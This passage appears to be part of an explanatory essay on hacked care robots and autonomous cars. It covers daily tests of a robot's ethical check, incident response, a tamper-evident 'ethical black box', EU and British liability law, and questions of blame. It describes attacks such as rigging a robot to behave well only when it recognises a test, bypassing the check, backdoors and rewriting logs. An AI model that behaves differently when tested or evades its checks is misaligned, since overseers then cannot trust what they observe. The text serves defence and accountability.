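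The maker can also test the ethical check every day with invented situations that have known answers. In the shell game, one such test would have exposed the minus sign. A clever intruder might program the robot to behave well whenever it recognises a test, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to lower their emissions during testing, so the tests need to look like ordinary work.

Once the maker suspects an attack, it should cut the affected robots off from the network but leave their power on. Restarting a robot erases any changes the intruder made to its working memory, along with the evidence of them. Meanwhile, each robot can switch to its reduced service, in which it calls nurses but gives out no medicine. The maker should also block any account or key the intruder may have, and stop all updates until it knows whether its update system is safe.

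If the update system is compromised, the manufacturer has to isolate every robot, including those that seem normal. Otherwise, it can start with the affected group, since the attacker may have wanted the whole fleet isolated.

Before anyone repairs the robots, investigators should copy the memory and storage of several of them. Someone outside the manufacturer should also hold a copy, because the manufacturer may have to pay for the harm and so has a reason to get rid of records that count against it.

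### The ethical black box

Winfield and Marina Jirotka, in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state, so investigators could find out why an accident happened. Christoph Lütge, a member of the German commission, wanted something similar for every car journey because, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, responsibility can pass back and forth between the driver and the car.

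To investigate an attack on ethical constraints, the box should record:

- the sensor readings and the world model that the robot built from them
- each action the planner proposed, with the check's predictions, scores and verdict
- the commands that reached the motors
- the version of the rules in use, and who approved any change
- logins, remote commands, messages and staff overrides

With all of these, investigators can often tell one kind of attack from another.

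| What the evidence shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The world model contains a person whom witnesses and other cameras didn't see | Sensor attack, or an ordinary perception error |
| The scores don't follow from the approved rules | Somebody changed the rules or the code |
| The arm moved without a verdict from the check | Commands bypassed the check |
| The planner proposed something harmful after an odd message or sign | Instruction attack or backdoor |

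An attacker may try to rewrite the record afterwards. The usual defence is to chain the entries with hashes, much as attestation does for files, so that changing an old entry changes all the later hash values. An intruder who controls the robot's computer could recalculate them, so the robot should send the latest value to an independent organisation, say once a minute. The intruder can then secretly rewrite only the entries made since the robot last sent a value. If the values stop arriving, the organisation knows that something may be wrong.

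The chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the box made them, but it can't show that they were true. A hacked main computer could send the box a false account of the robot's actions. The box should therefore have its own connections to the sensors and motors, so it can record the arm moving towards the wrong pills whatever the planner reports. Investigators can also rerun the approved rules on the recorded inputs and see whether they get the same scores.

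An intruder might erase evidence by flooding the data recorder with junk entries until they overwrite older ones. Designers can reserve separate space for each type of entry and lock entries from the hours around a suspected incident so they cannot be overwritten.

The law requires only part of this record. Regulation 155 requires cars to have a "forensic capability" for analysing attacks, but leaves the details to the maker. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of interventions and safety-software versions, available for five years after each upload. Autonomous machines must also record data on safety-related decisions made by software, and the data must be kept for one year. The law might not require a record that the robot ignored a refusal, if the rule about refusals doesn't count as safety-related.

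The Machinery Regulation provides for these records "exclusively" to show national authorities that the machine complies. An injured resident will also want to see them, but it isn't clear how courts will interpret "exclusively".

### Reporting and repair

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover robots sold before the act applied. The maker must also inform affected users, but the user may be the care home, which then has to tell residents and their doctors quickly in case anyone needs treatment.

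The act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if the attacker lacked the system owner's permission. If a home tampered with its own robot, this would therefore not trigger the required report, even if the residents were the victims.

Carmakers have a looser duty under Regulation 155, which requires them to report on their monitoring, including new attacks, at least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant". A yearly report is too slow for a hacked fleet, but the regulation sets no deadline in hours.

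Before restoring the robots' rules, the maker should close the intruder's way in and replace any exposed keys, or the intruder could return. The maker can then reissue the approved rules under a new version number, check them by attestation and with the invented situations, and return the robots to service in small groups.

Regulation 155 requires carmakers to deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe" but doesn't define what is reasonable. A set deadline for flaws that could injure people would be better, because many known robot flaws have no confirmed fix.

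### Who pays

The attacker is the most to blame and can be prosecuted and sued for damages. But victims often can't identify the attacker, and even if they can, the attacker may live abroad or have no money, so victims usually have to claim from the maker, operator or owner.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will change makers' liability for products they place on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product. An injured person must prove the damage, a defect and a link between the two, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take security requirements into account.

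Under the directive, a maker's liability isn't reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm. The preamble, published by the Council of the European Union, gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. If an intruder exploits the lack of a login to make a care robot hand out the wrong pills, the maker may have to compensate the resident in full, but it could then try to recover the money from the intruder.

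A successful hack doesn't prove a defect by itself, because the public isn't entitled to expect perfect security. But several rules make a defect easier to prove:

- The court must presume a defect if the maker fails to hand over relevant evidence that it has to disclose.
- The same applies if the robot lacks a log that the law requires, so a maker can't benefit from leaving out the black box where one is compulsory.
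- If the case is too technical for the victim to prove in the ordinary way, it may be enough to show that a defect is likely.
- According to the preamble, a court should be able to find a product defective because another from the same production series was. This could help many victims of one attack on a fleet.

The maker can challenge the first three with evidence of its own.

Makers can also argue that the defect probably arose after the sale, but this defence fails if the cause was software within the maker's control or a missing security update. Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This may protect a maker from liability for a truly new kind of attack, but it should become harder to use as AI tools make flaws easier to find.

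The directive doesn't itself require makers to supply updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act does. A maker could be liable if a lack of security updates causes damage, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*.

If the care home ignored an update, the robot's maker isn't liable for the missing update, but it may still be liable for a flaw the robot had when it was sold. The home could be liable under national law for its own carelessness. A court may also reduce compensation if the injured person negligently failed to install an update. That is fair to the owner of a household robot, but not to a resident, who doesn't manage the home's software.

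A company that replaces a robot's ethical rules and then sells or rents it out may count as a manufacturer itself, if the change is substantial and the original maker had no control over it.

The directive's main weakness here is its definition of damage, which covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and harm to some property and data. If a hacked robot ignored a resident's refusals for a month without injuring them, the resident would get no compensation under the directive and would have to rely on other national law.

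### A different approach in Great Britain

Under Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate the victims if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The victims don't have to prove that the car was defective. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the maker.

The policy may exclude the insured person's own injuries if that person made forbidden changes to the software or ignored an update that was obviously critical to safety. The act provides no similar exclusion for a stranger's attack.

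A hacked car may not count as "driving itself", since the act requires that no individual is controlling it. The car is still driving itself if an attacker changes the planner's weights, but if the attacker steers it remotely, an insurer could argue that an individual was in control and that this part of the act doesn't apply.

This approach is easier for people injured by a hacked car, because a dispute over security flaws need not delay their payment. But it doesn't cover care robots or robotic arms in warehouses. EU countries also have compulsory motor insurance, so people injured on the road there seldom have to rely on product liability alone.

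### Paying and being to blame

Someone can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by independent experts, treats compensation for victims separately from moral and legal blame. After an attack, a maker that worked carefully but was hacked by a highly skilled intruder may owe compensation but deserve little blame. If it knew a login was missing and did not add one, it shares the blame with the intruder, even if the case never reaches court.

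The same applies to operators. A home that kept using its robot after a nurse reported its strange choices is partly to blame for what happened next, but the nurse who trusted the robot before there was any sign of trouble is not.

### Does installing ethical rules create a greater duty to protect them?

A maker that installs ethical rules should probably take more care over their security, because it chose to create something an intruder can reverse. Since Vanderelst and Winfield published the shell game, it can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen this. It has probably also advertised the robot as ethical, which leads people to trust it with tasks they would otherwise supervise. Under the EU directive, courts consider how a maker presents its product and, if the product's purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. An ethical governor sold as a separate component could well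 be such a product.

However, a greater duty might discourage makers from installing ethical rules. It would be perverse if a maker could reduce its liability by removing the check that stops a robot from handing out the wrong pills. Residents are also entitled to a safe robot whether or not any of its software is labelled "ethical".

Under American common law, as summarized in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), someone who undertakes to protect another person and does it carelessly can be liable if this increases the risk, or if the other person suffers harm because they relied on the protection. Applying this rule to robots would make the duty depend on what the ethical component adds.

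A check that can only block actions adds no danger when an intruder switches it off, unless people have come to rely on it. Makers should have to give stronger protection to a component that can choose actions, because an intruder could use it to cause harm. A maker that leaves out an affordable check should also be responsible for the foreseeable harm that the check would have prevented.
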